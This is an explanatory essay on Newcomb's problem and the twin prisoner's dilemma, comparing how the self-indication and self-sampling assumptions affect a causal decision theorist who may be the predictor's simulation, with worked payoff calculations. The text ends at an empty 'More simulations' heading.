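# Self-indication and self-sampling as partners for causal decision theory when a predictor may be simulating you

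## What are the problem, the two principles and the standard of success?

Newcomb's problem is a thought experiment about rational choice. A predictor has already predicted what a chooser will do and set her rewards accordingly. Causal decision theory (CDT), which judges an act by what it causes, recommends the option that usually yields a thousand dollars, while the other option usually yields a million. Some philosophers and computer scientists think a causal reasoner can choose the million-dollar option without giving up her theory. If the predictor works by simulating her, she cannot be sure she isn't the simulation, whose choice causes the prediction. How strongly this favors the million-dollar option depends on the probability she assigns to being the simulation. The self-indication assumption and the self-sampling assumption are rival rules for assigning that probability, and they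 give different answers.

### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb thought of the problem, and the philosopher Robert Nozick, who named it after him, was the first to discuss it in print. Nozick (1969), in *Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice*, describes a being, the predictor, and you have enormous confidence in its power to predict your choices. You face two boxes. A transparent box holds $1,000 (K), and an opaque box holds either $1,000,000 (M) or nothing. You may take the opaque box alone ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"), and you keep whatever they contain. The predictor has already put M in the opaque box if it forecast one-boxing, and left it empty if it forecast two-boxing.

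| | Forecast: one box | Forecast: both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | M = $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | M + K = $1,001,000 | K = $1,000 |

*When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* (Neal 2026) requires that the chooser have ample time to think after the predictor has filled the boxes, because any earlier thinking might causally influence the prediction. If it did, the two main theories of choice would no longer clearly conflict.

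Evidential decision theory (EDT) tells her to choose the act with the highest expected value, using probabilities conditional on her performing that act. Suppose the predictor is right with probability R, whichever option people take. Her expected payoff is then R × M if she one-boxes and K + (1 − R) × M if she two-boxes. With R at 0.9, these are $900,000 and $101,000. One-boxing has the higher expected value whenever R exceeds 0.5005, so the predictor need only be slightly better than chance. Nozick presumed that everybody would take both boxes at an accuracy of 0.6, but Neal thinks many people would still take only one.

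Under CDT, she should choose the act whose causal consequences have the highest expected value. Let p be her probability that the million is already in the opaque box. Her choice can't change what the box contains, so p is the same for both options. One-boxing is worth pM and two-boxing is worth pM + K. Two-boxing is worth $1,000 more for every value of p, so the causal theorist doesn't need to estimate p or consider how good the predictor is. Nozick added a friend who can see into both boxes. The chooser knows without asking that the friend would advise taking both, whatever the friend sees.

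The same clash appears in the prisoner's dilemma when the two players think alike. Each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* describes a version with psychological twins. If one twin cooperates, she has good evidence that the other does too, but they have no contact and her choice doesn't affect the other's. An evidential reasoner therefore cooperates and a causal reasoner defects. One-boxing and cooperating with a twin are the same kind of answer, so both are called the "cooperative verdict" here.

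### If the chooser might be the simulation

The causal argument assumes that the chooser decides after the prediction has been made. Neal (2006), in *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning*, denied that she can know this. On his view a highly accurate predictor has to simulate the chooser's thinking (a claim that needs its own defence), and if a simulation of a mind is itself conscious, the simulated chooser seems to face the same two boxes and thinks the same thoughts. The chooser cannot find out whether she is real by asking herself, because the simulation would ask itself the same question.

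In the simplest version, the predictor runs one simulation and uses the simulation's choice as its forecast. Let q, the simulation credence, be the chooser's probability that she is the simulation. A causal reasoner works out what her act would cause if she is the simulation and what it would cause if she is not.

Suppose she is the simulation. If she one-boxes, the predictor puts M in the opaque box, and if she two-boxes, the predictor leaves it empty. The real chooser will collect the contents of the opaque box whether she later takes one box or two, so the simulated act of one-boxing adds exactly M to what the real chooser receives. Now suppose she is the real chooser. The predictor has filled the box or has not, and one-boxing throws away K. Weighting the two cases by their probabilities gives

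advantage of one-boxing = qM − (1 − q)K.

The advantage is positive when qM exceeds (1 − q)K, or equivalently when q exceeds K/(M + K). With Newcomb's stakes this threshold is 1/1001, so a causal reasoner should take one box if she assigns even a 0.1% probability to being the simulation. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, give the case of an even split. At q = 1/2, one-boxing is better by $500,000 − $500 = $499,500.

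The probability p that the box is already full drops out, as it did in the ordinary causal argument. The calculation also doesn't use any correlation between her choice and anyone else's. When she considers being the simulation, she holds the real chooser's act fixed, and when she considers being the real chooser, she holds the simulation's act fixed. The result comes from her uncertainty about which of the two she is. The formula does depend on her simulated choice alone determining the forecast. If the predictor polls several simulations, one vote may not change the forecast, so the M term shrinks.

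In the formula, a simulated chooser values a million dollars that she will never hold. Neal explained why she might by supposing that the simulated "you" has sympathy for the real one, or that you meant all along to give the money to a worthy cause. From here on, I assume that a simulated chooser wants the real chooser to get the money, unless a case states otherwise. Without this assumption, she gains nothing from filling a box that somebody else will open, so the qM term vanishes. Only the possibility that she is real then counts, and in that case two-boxing gets her $1,000 more.

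This assumption can fail even for a perfect copy. In *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*, Armstrong (2017) points out that two nationalists may both believe "my country right or wrong" and still want opposite things, because "my" refers to a different country for each. If a chooser wants a particular charity funded, her simulation wants that too, but if she wants money for *herself*, her simulation wants money for itself. Cooper and colleagues avoid this problem by giving each final outcome a single utility in their formal model, whichever instance of the agent is acting.

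### Where q comes from

A chooser may know everything about the set-up, including that exactly one simulation of her runs, and still not know whether she is that simulation. Philosophers call this kind of uncertainty self-locating. It concerns who, where or when one is within a world, rather than which world is actual.

The standard test case is the Sleeping Beauty problem, which Adam Elga introduced to the philosophical literature in 2000. Experimenters put Beauty to sleep on Sunday and toss a fair coin. They wake her on Monday and later put her back to sleep. If the coin landed heads, they do not wake her again until the experiment is over. If it landed tails, they give her a drug that erases her memory of Monday and wake her on Tuesday. She knows these rules, but she cannot tell on waking which day it is. What probability should she give to heads when she wakes?

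One camp answers 1/2. Beauty knew on Sunday that she would wake at least once however the coin fell, so she learns nothing about the coin by waking. The other camp answers 1/3. In 1,000 runs, she would wake about 500 times after heads and about 1,000 times after tails, so only a third of the awakenings follow heads. Armstrong notes that frequencies do not settle the dispute, since heads comes up in half of the runs and the two camps disagree about whether to count runs or awakenings.

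Each answer follows from a general principle. Under the self-sampling assumption (SSA), an agent should reason as if it were drawn at random, within each possible world, from a set of observers called its reference class, without favouring worlds where that class is larger. The class can be narrow, such as only Beauty's awakenings in this experiment or only the players of one Newcomb game, or as broad as all human beings. Under the self-indication assumption (SIA), an agent should weight each possible world by the expected number of agents there who are in the same situation as itself.

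A little notation makes the difference exact. Let P(w) be the prior probability of world w, let n(w) be the number of agents in w who are in exactly your situation, and let c(w) be the number of members of your reference class in w. Then the two rules give world w a weight of

- SSA: P(w) × n(w)/c(w)
- SIA: P(w) × n(w)

and the probability of w is its weight divided by the sum of the weights of all the worlds. Within a world, both rules spread the probability evenly over the n(w) agents.

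For Beauty, each awakening counts as one agent. SIA gives heads a weight of 1/2 × 1 = 1/2 and tails a weight of 1/2 × 2 = 1, so the probability of heads is (1/2)/(3/2) = 1/3. The three possible awakenings (Monday after heads, Monday after tails, Tuesday after tails) are equally likely. SSA with the narrow class gives heads 1/2 × 1/1 and tails 1/2 × 2/2, so heads stays at 1/2. The probability of tails is split equally between the two days, so Beauty thinks Monday is three times as likely as Tuesday.

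The number c(w) appears only in the SSA weight, so SIA users can leave the reference class unspecified, provided it is wide enough to include everyone they might be. Authors differ in how they use these names. Nick Bostrom, whose work made both terms standard, used SIA only for the step of favouring worlds with more observers in the reference class, which could be added to SSA. Neal shows that the class then cancels, because this step multiplies a world's weight by c(w) and SSA divides by c(w). Armstrong and most current discussions use SIA for the combination, which Cooper and colleagues call generalised thirding.

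### What counts as getting it right

A self-locating rule might be right because it fits the evidence, or because it leads a causal reasoner to good choices. Under the second standard, good choices are usually defined as those that match the ex ante optimal policy. A policy is a rule for choosing, which may include some randomness ("one-box with probability 0.9"). The ex ante optimal policy is the one with the highest expected value judged before the game, counting its effect on every copy of the agent who will follow it. CDT's own verdict in the ordinary Newcomb problem can't define good choices, because that verdict is in dispute.

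Cooper and colleagues illustrate this with a predictor who is right only 75 per cent of the time. A policy of one-boxing is worth 0.75 × $1,000,000 = $750,000. A policy of two-boxing is worth 0.25 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $251,000. So the ex ante optimal policy is to one-box, and a self-locating rule reproduces the cooperative verdict if a causal reasoner who uses it one-boxes too.

A causal decision theorist may reject this standard on two grounds. The first is that it is evidential, because Cooper and colleagues compute a policy's value by conditioning on the agent's having that policy. They acknowledge that this can conflict with causal reasoning. If the predictor read the agent's genes at birth, a later commitment to one-box cannot influence the forecast, so causal ex ante reasoning still favours two-boxing, while the evidential calculation favours one-boxing. This objection is weaker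 when the predictor simulates the agent. Before the predictor examines her, her policy is among the causes of what the simulation will do, so the causal and evidential calculations agree at that point.

The second ground holds even then. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, defenders of CDT can accept that it is rational for anyone who expects to meet the predictor to cultivate a disposition to one-box, and still hold that the act of one-boxing is irrational once the boxes are full. On this view, Newcomb's problem rewards irrationality, and the wealth of one-boxers does not show how one should choose. Someone who accepts this will not think her beliefs ought to help her follow the ex ante policy. The standard still tests whether a causal reasoner can match the results of an evidential one by changing only her self-locating beliefs, and the case for SIA as CDT's partner rests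 on a claim that she can.

Comparing a policy judged in advance with an act chosen on the spot also requires the concept of ratifiability, because the causal value of an act can depend on what the agent's other instances do. A policy is ratifiable when no single instance would gain by deviating from it, given that the others follow it. Suppose the predictor runs two simulations and fills the opaque box only if both one-box. A simulated chooser's one-boxing is then worth $1,000,000 if she expects the other simulation to one-box, and nothing if she expects it to two-box. So "always one-box" and "always two-box" are both ratifiable, though the first yields $1,000,000 and the second $1,000.

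Ratifiability is therefore a weak test, as an example from Cooper and colleagues shows. In their prisoner's dilemma between twins, one twin has to choose twice, with amnesia in between, and her behaviour tracks the other's imperfectly. For a causal reasoner who uses SIA, cooperating with a probability of about 0.88 is ratifiable and is the best policy available. Cooperating with a probability of about 0.36 is also ratifiable, but it is the worst policy. We can ask that a self-locating rule make the ex ante optimal policy ratifiable, so that a causal reasoner who already follows that policy has no reason to abandon it. Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein proved in 1997 that SIA does this in problems where all the instances are exact copies.

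The 75-per-cent predictor shows that the choice between SIA and SSA can change what a causal reasoner does. Cooper and colleagues imagine that he tosses a coin. On heads he runs no simulation and fills the opaque box at random; on tails he simulates the chooser and follows her choice. As in Sleeping Beauty, there is one chooser after heads and two after tails. SIA makes the three possible positions equally likely, so q, the probability of being the simulation, is 1/3. SSA with the narrow class gives half the probability to tails and half of that to being the simulation, so q = 1/4. With a million dollars at stake, both values are hundreds of times larger than the threshold of 1/1001, and the causal reasoner one-boxes either way. If the large prize is only $2,500, the threshold K/(M + K) rises to 2/7, or about 0.286, and she one-boxes if she reasons by SIA but two-boxes if she reasons by SSA.

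## Must an accurate predictor simulate you?

A causal reasoner has a reason to one-box only if she might be a simulation, and Nozick doesn't mention simulations when he describes the predictor. The argument that she might be one rests on two claims. The first is that the predictor can forecast almost everybody's choice correctly only by simulating each chooser's thinking in detail. The second is that a simulation that detailed is conscious and cannot tell whether it is the simulation or the real chooser. If both claims are true, she may be the simulation, and so she has a causal reason to one-box.

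### Where the argument came from

Scott Aaronson's November 2005 blog post *Dude, it's like you read my mind* proposed a way to win the million and still believe that the future doesn't affect the past. Aaronson, a computer scientist, defined "you" as anything that suffices to predict your future behaviour. On this definition, a predictor who can forecast your choices as well as you can must contain another copy of you. Aaronson thought that forecasting even this one choice would require such a copy, because a chooser can make it depend on anything in her head. The chooser in his example remembers a summer camp, a counsellor and some hidden candy bars, counts 27 letters in the three names, and takes one box because 27 is odd. To predict her choice reliably, a predictor has to get those memories right too. Aaronson called the task "you-complete", after the term in complexity theory for a problem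 in a class whose solution would give a way to solve every problem in that class.

Neal published the argument in 2006 and said that the philosophy journal *Mind* had rejected a paper he wrote on it twenty years earlier. He meant it as a warning about fantastic assumptions. People agree to imagine a near-perfect predictor, he argued, but keep reasoning from premises that hold only in a world without one, such as the premise that anyone deliberating about the boxes is made of flesh and blood. He also answered Nozick's point that a friend who can see into both boxes would advise taking both. If the chooser is a simulation, the friend may not be there, and a friend who is there and understands the set-up will advise taking only one.

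*Simulation-aware causal decision theory* reaches the same idea independently, as did a blogger called Count Iblis in December 2005. The idea that a predictor might copy the chooser is older. As Neal points out, the philosopher David Lewis wrote in 1979 that the best way to predict his choice would be to make a replica of him and watch what it did. Lewis did not add that he would then be unable to tell whether he was the replica.

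### One simulation, worked through

Neal's paper of August 2026 gives the fullest calculation. In its scenario, the participant knows that the predictor measures her brain and body in an examination room, simulates her deliberation faster than real time, and fills the boxes before she reaches the room where she will choose.

Neal assumes that nothing she knows bears on whether she is real, so she gives each possibility a probability of 1/2. SIA and SSA agree here, because the predictor certainly runs exactly one simulation and there is only one possible world to consider. The real participant's payoffs are:

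| | You take one box | You take both | Gain from one-boxing |
|---|---|---|---|
| You are real, and the simulation took one box | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 | −$1,000 |
| You are real, and the simulation took both | $0 | $1,000 | −$1,000 |
| You are the simulation, and the real you will take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 | $1,000,000 |
| You are the simulation, and the real you will take both | $1,001,000 | $1,000 | $1,000,000 |

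Two-boxing no longer dominates, because it is better in the top two rows and worse in the bottom two. How much a causal reasoner gains by one-boxing depends only on whether she is real or simulated. If the two are equally likely, her expected gain is the $499,500 calculated earlier.

The evidential reasoner also has to estimate what her other self does. If the predictor's accuracy is R, she expects her other self to match her choice with probability R. The expected payoffs are then

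- one box: $1,000,000 × R + $1,001,000 × (1 − R)/2
- both boxes: $1,000 × R + $1,001,000 × (1 − R)/2

and one-boxing is better by $999,000 × R. When R is close to 1, this is almost exactly twice the causal figure.

Neal's explanation is that there are two instances of the chooser. The causal calculation measures only what one instance brings about by one-boxing. If both one-box, the total benefit is 2 × $499,500 = $999,000. The evidential calculation also includes what her act indicates about the other instance. One-boxing raises the probability that the other one-boxes from 1 − R to R, an increase of 2R − 1, and the other's one-boxing is worth $499,500 on average. Adding this to the causal benefit of $499,500 gives $499,500 + (2R − 1) × $499,500 = $999,000 × R. At R = 1/2 her act is no evidence about what the other instance does, and the two theories give the same figure.

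The causal figure is smaller because each instance controls either the real act or the prediction. Cooper and colleagues contrast this with theories on which a person chooses something more abstract, such as the output of her reasoning, and so determines both. Someone who thought of her decision that way would credit one-boxing with the whole $999,000.

Neal says that a causal reasoner one-boxes at any value of R, but this depends on where the errors come from. In his calculation, the simulated choice always determines what goes into the box, and the predictor is wrong only when the real participant chooses differently. He also mentions another kind of error, in which the simulation is accurate but a careless assistant sometimes fills the box wrongly. One-boxing in the simulation then raises the probability of a full box only from 1 − R to R. The causal advantage of one-boxing becomes ½(2R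 − 1) × $1,000,000 − $500, which is positive only when R exceeds 0.5005, the same threshold as for an evidential reasoner.

### Does accuracy require a simulation?

A moderately accurate predictor clearly doesn't need to simulate you. EDT and CDT already conflict once R passes 0.5005, and Neal shows how a predictor could do much better than that by sorting people into categories based on ordinary facts, such as whether they have studied philosophy. In one of his examples, 80 per cent of people belong to a category in which 5 per cent take one box, and the other 20 per cent belong to a category in which 55 per cent do. If the predictor forecasts the majority choice in each category, he correctly predicts 73 per cent of the one-boxers and 89 per cent of the two-boxers. To make the two rates equal, he can forecast one-boxing for everyone in the smaller category and for a random 14 per cent of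 the larger one. He then correctly predicts 77 per cent of each group.

To collect the data, the predictor would have to deceive people. Their answers to a hypothetical question may not match what they would do for real money, so the predictor would first have to convince a large sample that they were facing a genuine predictor, and record what they did. The psychologists Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky ran a similar experiment in 1992, for small stakes. They told 40 people that a program had predicted their choice from their earlier answers to prisoner's dilemma questions, and 65 per cent took one box. No such program existed, but Shafir and Tversky later found that a simple rule applied to the earlier answers would have been right about 70 per cent of the time. Neal thinks this is an overestimate, because they chose the rule using the same 40 people.

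A category predictor doesn't simulate anyone. If the chooser knows that he works this way, q, her credence that she is a simulation, is zero, and she takes both boxes if she reasons causally. So the simulation argument has to rest on predictors who are almost never wrong.

Neal defends that narrower claim by arguing that some people's choices depend on details that no category captures. A participant may choose differently because a particular memory comes to mind, or because her pencil breaks mid-calculation. He thinks the predictor has to simulate both her thoughts and the room she is sitting in to reach an accuracy of 0.9999. *Simulation-aware causal decision theory* gives a related reason. If the predictor had no access to some process in the chooser's head, she could defeat him by using that process to decide.

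Readers of Aaronson's post objected to this step within hours. One argued that the predictor needs to know only which box you will pick, and that this may depend on only a small part of your brain. Aaronson replied that you could make the choice depend on any part you liked. Another reader answered that people have limited computing power and can't base a decision on just anything. Aaronson then made the weaker claim that the predictor must be able to forecast your choice and whatever else that choice might be sensitive to, so a second instance of you has to exist at least at the moment of choosing.

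Even the weaker claim is about what a chooser *might* do, whereas a predictor's record depends on what people actually do. Suppose a predictor that uses no simulation is always right about people with settled habits of thought and right half the time about erratic choosers. If a fraction f of people are erratic, the predictor's accuracy is 1 − f/2, which reaches 0.9999 if no more than one person in 5,000 is erratic. Most people who think hard about the boxes probably aren't that predictable, but this is a guess about psychology, and "you-completeness" doesn't establish it. A flawless record over a few hundred games is even weaker evidence that the predictor simulates people.

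The argument may also make people who accept it easier to predict. One of Aaronson's readers imagined that everyone had come to know and accept it. The predictor would then only have to check whether a person knew the argument, and since it wouldn't need to simulate her, she could safely take both boxes. Aaronson jokingly conceded the point. But if she did reason that way, her acceptance of the argument would no longer be a reliable sign that she would one-box, and the predictor would need to examine her more closely.

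Neal argued in 2006 that, because Nozick ruled out backward causation, anyone who thinks a near-perfect predictor poses a serious paradox should at least hint at how he predicts without a simulation. This is a fair demand when the predictor is supposed to be nearly infallible about *every* careful chooser, but it has less force when he is only supposed to be accurate on average.

Physics may stop the predictor from simulating her well enough. In a classical world he could in principle measure every molecule and calculate what it would do. In quantum physics, the no-cloning theorem prevents anyone from duplicating an unknown quantum state without disturbing it, so he can't make a perfect copy. What remains open is whether thought depends only on coarser features of the brain, which he could measure safely. Neal says that nobody knows. His own guess is that a predictor could in principle create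 a conscious being quite similar to the participant, but that for some participants this being would often choose differently. (He notes that the difficulty disappears if the participant is a program on a digital computer in an artificial environment, since a predictor could copy it exactly. He treats this as a separate problem, because the right choice for a program may not be the right choice for a person.)

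These limits weaken the inference from accuracy to simulation, because they suggest that no predictor could be as accurate as the inference requires. They weaken the causal calculation much less. A chooser who knows that an imperfect simulation of her will determine what goes into the box can still wonder whether she is that simulation, and her $499,500 doesn't depend on the other instance making the same choice.

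Aaronson also addressed unpredictable choosers. If someone one-boxes with probability p, the predictor can learn p and fill the opaque box with the same probability. The chooser's expected payoff is then $1,000,000 × p + $1,000 × (1 − p), which is highest when p = 1. But as Neal observes, this predictor is right only half the time when p = 1/2, so it is no longer the near-perfect predictor that the argument began with.

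### Would the simulation be someone?

Neal assumes functionalism, the view that whether a system has a mind depends on how its states work together, not on what it is made of. On this view, a sufficiently detailed simulation of a thinking person is also a thinking person. Someone who rejects functionalism might think that a simulation of her is a "zombie", which processes information as she does but has no experiences. Since she knows she has experiences, she knows she isn't the simulation. Neal thinks she should therefore treat the predictor like one who uses categories, and take both boxes.

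The argument can still lead her to one-box if she is unsure of functionalism. Suppose she gives it a probability of 10 per cent and accepts the rest of the argument. Under SSA with the narrow class, her probability of being the simulation is 5 per cent. Under SIA it is about 9 per cent, because there are twice as many choosers in her situation if functionalism is true. Both are far above the 1/1001 she needs to one-box at Newcomb's stakes.

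A simulation could also be conscious and still differ from the chooser in a way she can detect. Suppose the predictor leaves thoughts about being simulated out of the simulation, because most people never have them. A chooser who wonders whether she is simulated can then conclude that she is real. But the predictor can leave these thoughts out without losing accuracy only if they don't affect her choice. If she takes one box because she thinks she may be the simulation, a predictor who omits that thought will predict her choice wrongly.

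She also has to care what happens to the real participant. *Simulation-aware causal decision theory* concedes that the argument may fail here. Neal doubts that a simulated chooser could coherently be indifferent to the real one. She would have to care about "me" but not about people who resemble her, however closely, and since she changes from minute to minute, she would then be indifferent to her own future. This is less convincing than the rest of his case. Most people care about their own future because they expect to live it, and a simulation that the predictor is about to switch off does not expect to enjoy the real participant's million.

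### Are the boxes already filled?

In the standard statement of Newcomb's problem, the predictor has already settled what is in the boxes when the chooser begins to deliberate. But a simulated chooser deliberates before the predictor fills the real boxes. A defender of two-boxing can therefore object that a chooser who doubts that the contents are already settled is no longer facing Newcomb's problem.

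Neal accepts that one may read the problem as excluding simulated participants. One of his own conditions is that participants believe they know the set-up, and a participant who might be a simulation can't be confident that the boxes were filled before the choice. But if this disqualifies the scenario, he says, then Newcomb's problem with a nearly perfect predictor is impossible, because such a predictor has to simulate the participant. A two-boxer who insists on this reading must therefore give up the case in which one-boxing seems most attractive.

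Having an honest predictor tell the real participant that she is real doesn't help. If the simulation is told the same thing, the participant learns nothing from it. If the simulation isn't told, the predictor has simulated someone in a different situation from the participant's, and his forecast may be wrong as a result.

One of Aaronson's readers suggested that a simulated world contains no real commitment, since whoever runs it can wait for the choice and then decide what is in the boxes. Aaronson replied that the simulated chooser still aims to maximise what her real counterpart earns, and the real boxes obey ordinary physical laws, so the contents of her simulated boxes are irrelevant. Neal mentions, but sets aside, the more worrying possibility that there may be no real participant and no money anywhere. Both choices would then be worthless, so this possibility shrinks the advantage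 of one-boxing without reversing it.

The order of events is ordinary. The simulated chooser acts first, then the predictor fills the boxes, and then the real chooser acts. In the discussion under *Simulation-aware causal decision theory*, a commenter compares the chooser to someone who knows she descends from a famous person but not whether she is the grandchild or the great-grandchild. People are often unsure of their place in a sequence, and this creates no special difficulty for causal reasoning.

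### Should the predictor's method matter?

Neal holds that a causal reasoner gets every version right, taking both boxes when the predictor uses categories and one box when he simulates. Many one-boxers find this unsatisfying. The category predictor is right 77 per cent of the time. A predictor who simulates the chooser with probability 0.54 and otherwise fills the box at random is also right 77 per cent of the time, since 0.54 + ½ × 0.46 = 0.77. In both games one-boxers average $770,000 and two-boxers $231,000, yet a causal reasoner who knows the method takes both boxes in the first and one box in the second. If the reason to one-box is that one-boxers end up richer, it applies equally to both games.

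Neal replies that the predictor's method is what a chooser ought to care about. He imagines a town settled by Norwegians and Italians, who differ in ways such as religion, reading and diet, and a predictor that uses these differences to reach an accuracy of 0.8. The chooser doesn't know which differences affect her decision. But if she knew how her background had shaped both her own choice and the earlier choices that the predictor studied, she would see that taking both boxes gains her an extra $1,000. This is true of every causal story that might be correct, so Neal concludes that she should take both boxes even though she doesn't know which story is correct.

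Neal supports this with the smoking lesion, a standard example in which a lesion causes cancer and makes people more likely to smoke, but smoking itself is harmless. Almost everyone agrees that a person who enjoys smoking should smoke. Neal adds a version in which the lesion affects how people make decisions, and asks whether someone should pay to learn whether she has it. Under EDT, she apparently should pay, and then smoke whatever the answer is. Neal considers this plainly irrational. The philosopher Arif Ahmed, who defends EDT, rejects this style of argument. Smoking is evidence of the bad outcome before she has the information but not afterwards, so he thinks she faces two different problems and may choose differently in each. He says that anyone who insists on the same choice in both is assuming that EDT is false.

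The simulation argument can't settle that dispute, because nobody in the town is a simulation. But it does remove some of EDT's intuitive support. People find one-boxing most appealing when the predictor is almost never wrong, and if Neal is right about how such a predictor must work, a causal reasoner one-boxes in that case too.

Cooper and colleagues suggest that the argument might extend to predictors who don't simulate, if whether you should identify with something depends only on how it behaves or functions. On this view, if the predictor's forecast is certain to match your act, you should treat the forecast as an exact copy of yourself and allow that you might be "an entity in Newcomb's Demon's mind". This is close to Aaronson's definition of "you", and it would make the predictor's method irrelevant whenever the match is exact. A forecast that is right 77 per cent of the time is not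 an exact match, so the suggestion doesn't cover it as it stands.

The suggestion also changes what the chooser is uncertain about. A functionalist has reason to think that a detailed simulation could be having her present experience, so "I may be the simulation" is a claim about who she is, and it could be true. But a forecast derived from her height and education has no experiences. To give a positive probability to being that forecast, she would have to base it on how closely the forecast tracks her choice, even though she can tell that she isn't the forecast.

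## What if you know how many simulations are run?

Suppose the predictor runs exactly N simulations of each chooser, and she knows it. Every world she thinks possible then contains N + 1 people in her situation, N of them simulated and one real. SIA and SSA may still disagree about which of these worlds is actual. If some contain more people outside the game than others, for example, SSA with a broad reference class favours the emptier ones. But both principles divide a world's probability evenly among the people there who are in her situation, so in each world she has the same chance of being a simulation:

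q = N/(N + 1).

With one simulation, q is 1/2, with three it is 3/4, and with 99 it is 0.99. The choice of principle doesn't change q, and neither does the choice of reference class, unless she excludes simulations from it and so assumes that she is real. The two principles can give different values of q only when N is uncertain, as they did for the predictor who tossed a coin.

### Why split the probability evenly?

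Both principles depend on the even split, so it needs a defence. In *Are You Living in a Computer Simulation?*, Bostrom (2003) argues that if you know that a fraction x of observers like you are simulated, and nothing you know bears on whether you are one of them, your credence that you are simulated should be x. He compares this to knowing that a fraction x of people carry a stretch of junk DNA that has no noticeable effects. Until you take a test, your credence that you carry it should be x. He adds that if nearly all observers are simulated and everyone bets on being simulated, nearly everyone wins.

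Bostrom distinguishes this from the premise of the doomsday argument, in which our early place in human history is evidence that humanity will probably not last long. To accept that premise, you have to reason as if you were a random one of all the people who will ever live, ignoring your knowledge of which century you are in. A chooser who can't tell whether she is simulated doesn't have that kind of knowledge about her own position.

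*Against Self-Location* (2024) rejects the even split. No physical process assigns you to be either a real person or an identical simulation, so on this view no credence about which one you are is rationally compelling, and both high and low credences are permissible. The DNA comparison doesn't answer this argument, because inheritance is a physical process that gives the sequence to some people and not to others.

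If the objection is right, it weakens the causal case for one-boxing under both SIA and SSA. A chooser facing one simulation may then set q at 1/2 and take one box, or set it at 1/10,000 and take both. She would need a very low credence to take both boxes, though, since even at q = 0.01, one-boxing is better by $10,000 − $990 = $9,010.

### From several choices to one forecast

With one simulation, the simulated choice settles the forecast. With several, the predictor needs a counting rule that turns their choices into one forecast, and a simulated chooser affects the money only if she is pivotal, meaning that her choice changes the forecast given what the other simulations do. Let v be the probability that she is pivotal if she is a simulation. Then

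advantage of one-boxing = q × v × M − (1 − q) × K = (N × v × M − K)/(N + 1).

She should take one box when N × v exceeds K/M, which is 1/1,000 at Newcomb's stakes. Adding simulations raises N but can lower v much faster.

Suppose the predictor draws one of the N simulations at random and predicts that you will choose as it did. Each simulation has a 1/N chance of determining the prediction, so N × v = 1 and the advantage is (M − K)/(N + 1). This is positive for every N as long as M is larger than K. It is $249,750 with three simulations and $9,794 with 101. The advantage shrinks because M − K is divided among more instances, but if all N + 1 of them one-box, their shares still add up to M − K.

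Suppose the large prize is only $990 and there are two simulations. A policy of one-boxing then earns $990 and a policy of two-boxing earns $1,000, so two-boxing is better. A chooser who gives probability 2/3 to being a simulation can reach the same answer. Under a random draw, a simulation's choice counts only half the time, so the expected gain from one-boxing is 2/3 × $495 − 1/3 × $1,000, a loss of $3.33. An easy mistake is to credit each simulation with the whole $990, which gives 2/3 × $990 − 1/3 × $1,000 = $327 in favour of one-boxing.

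Under a unanimity rule, the predictor fills the opaque box only if all N simulations one-box. Each simulation can then be responsible for the whole million, because any one of them can prevent it by two-boxing. If each one-boxes independently with probability p, a given simulation is pivotal with probability p^(N−1), the chance that all the others one-box. If the agent is sure that the others will one-box, she gains (N × M − K)/(N + 1) on average by one-boxing, or $749,750 with three simulations. This gain grows with N, so anyone who can inflate the number of simulations can influence her. If she is sure that the others will two-box, she is never pivotal and loses K/(N + 1) on average by one-boxing.

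With three simulations, each instance does better by one-boxing when p is above 0.018 and by two-boxing when p is below it. At exactly 0.018 she is indifferent, so that policy is also ratifiable, but it earns only about $988, less than she would get by always two-boxing.

### Three simulations and a majority vote

A predictor who can't simulate a person perfectly might simulate her several times, with some randomness to represent what he doesn't know, and predict whatever most of the simulations do. Neal considers this majority rule with three simulations. The participant chooses a probability p of taking one box, and assumes that the other three instances of her use the same p but randomize independently.

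She is simulated with probability 3/4. If she is, her choice matters only when the other two simulations split, which happens with probability 2p(1 − p). If she is real, one-boxing costs her $1,000. So the advantage of one-boxing is

3/4 × 2p(1 − p) × $1,000,000 − 1/4 × $1,000.

When this is zero, she has no reason to regret either outcome of her randomizing. That requires p(1 − p) = 1/6,000, and the larger solution is p = 0.999833. CDT and EDT agree on this calculation because she learns about the other instances from her p, and learns nothing more about them from the outcome of her own randomizing.

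An outside observer who wanted the real participant to earn as much as possible would pick the same p. A policy's expected payoff is $1,000,000 times the chance that at least two simulations one-box, plus $1,000 times the chance that the real participant takes both boxes. Its rate of change in p is four times the advantage calculated above, because there are four instances. The payoff therefore stops rising at the p where each instance is indifferent.

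The best policy earns $1,000,000.08, eight cents more than always one-boxing. Taking both boxes about once in 6,000 times brings the real participant an extra 17 cents on average, but the small risk that two simulations both two-box and leave the opaque box empty costs about 8 cents. The policy is stable because at a slightly higher p, two-boxing would be better and she would lower p, while at a slightly lower p she would raise it.

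Neal thinks the eight-cent gain refutes the idea, which he suspects lies behind some arguments for one-boxing, that real and simulated participants are one person who necessarily makes one choice. Someone who thought that way would compare only $1,000,000 with $1,000 and never consider randomizing. The gain arises because the real participant sometimes takes both boxes while most of her simulations take one. But all four instances in his calculation use the same p. Someone who regards them as carrying out a single policy, with separate coin tosses, also arrives at p = 0.999833, so the example doesn't count against that view.

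Neal's equation has further consequences that he doesn't draw out. If every instance always one-boxes, the other two simulations never split, so no simulation is pivotal. Taking one box then costs each instance an expected $250, so always one-boxing is not ratifiable. If every instance always two-boxes, no simulation is pivotal either. One-boxing would again cost an expected $250, so always two-boxing is ratifiable. A causal reasoner who is 75 per cent confident that she is a simulation can therefore settle on two-boxing and leave with $1,000.

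The condition p(1 − p) = 1/6,000 also has a smaller solution, p = 0.000167. This policy is ratifiable but unstable. A slightly higher p makes one-boxing better, which pushes p up towards 0.999833, while a slightly lower p makes two-boxing better, which pushes p down to zero. The policy also earns less than any other, eight cents less than always two-boxing.

Never one-boxing does much worse than always one-boxing, which falls only eight cents short of the best policy. But with three simulations, a chooser would rarely be stuck with never one-boxing, because she does better by one-boxing whenever she thinks there is more than a 1 in 3,000 chance that the other two simulations split.

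### More simulations

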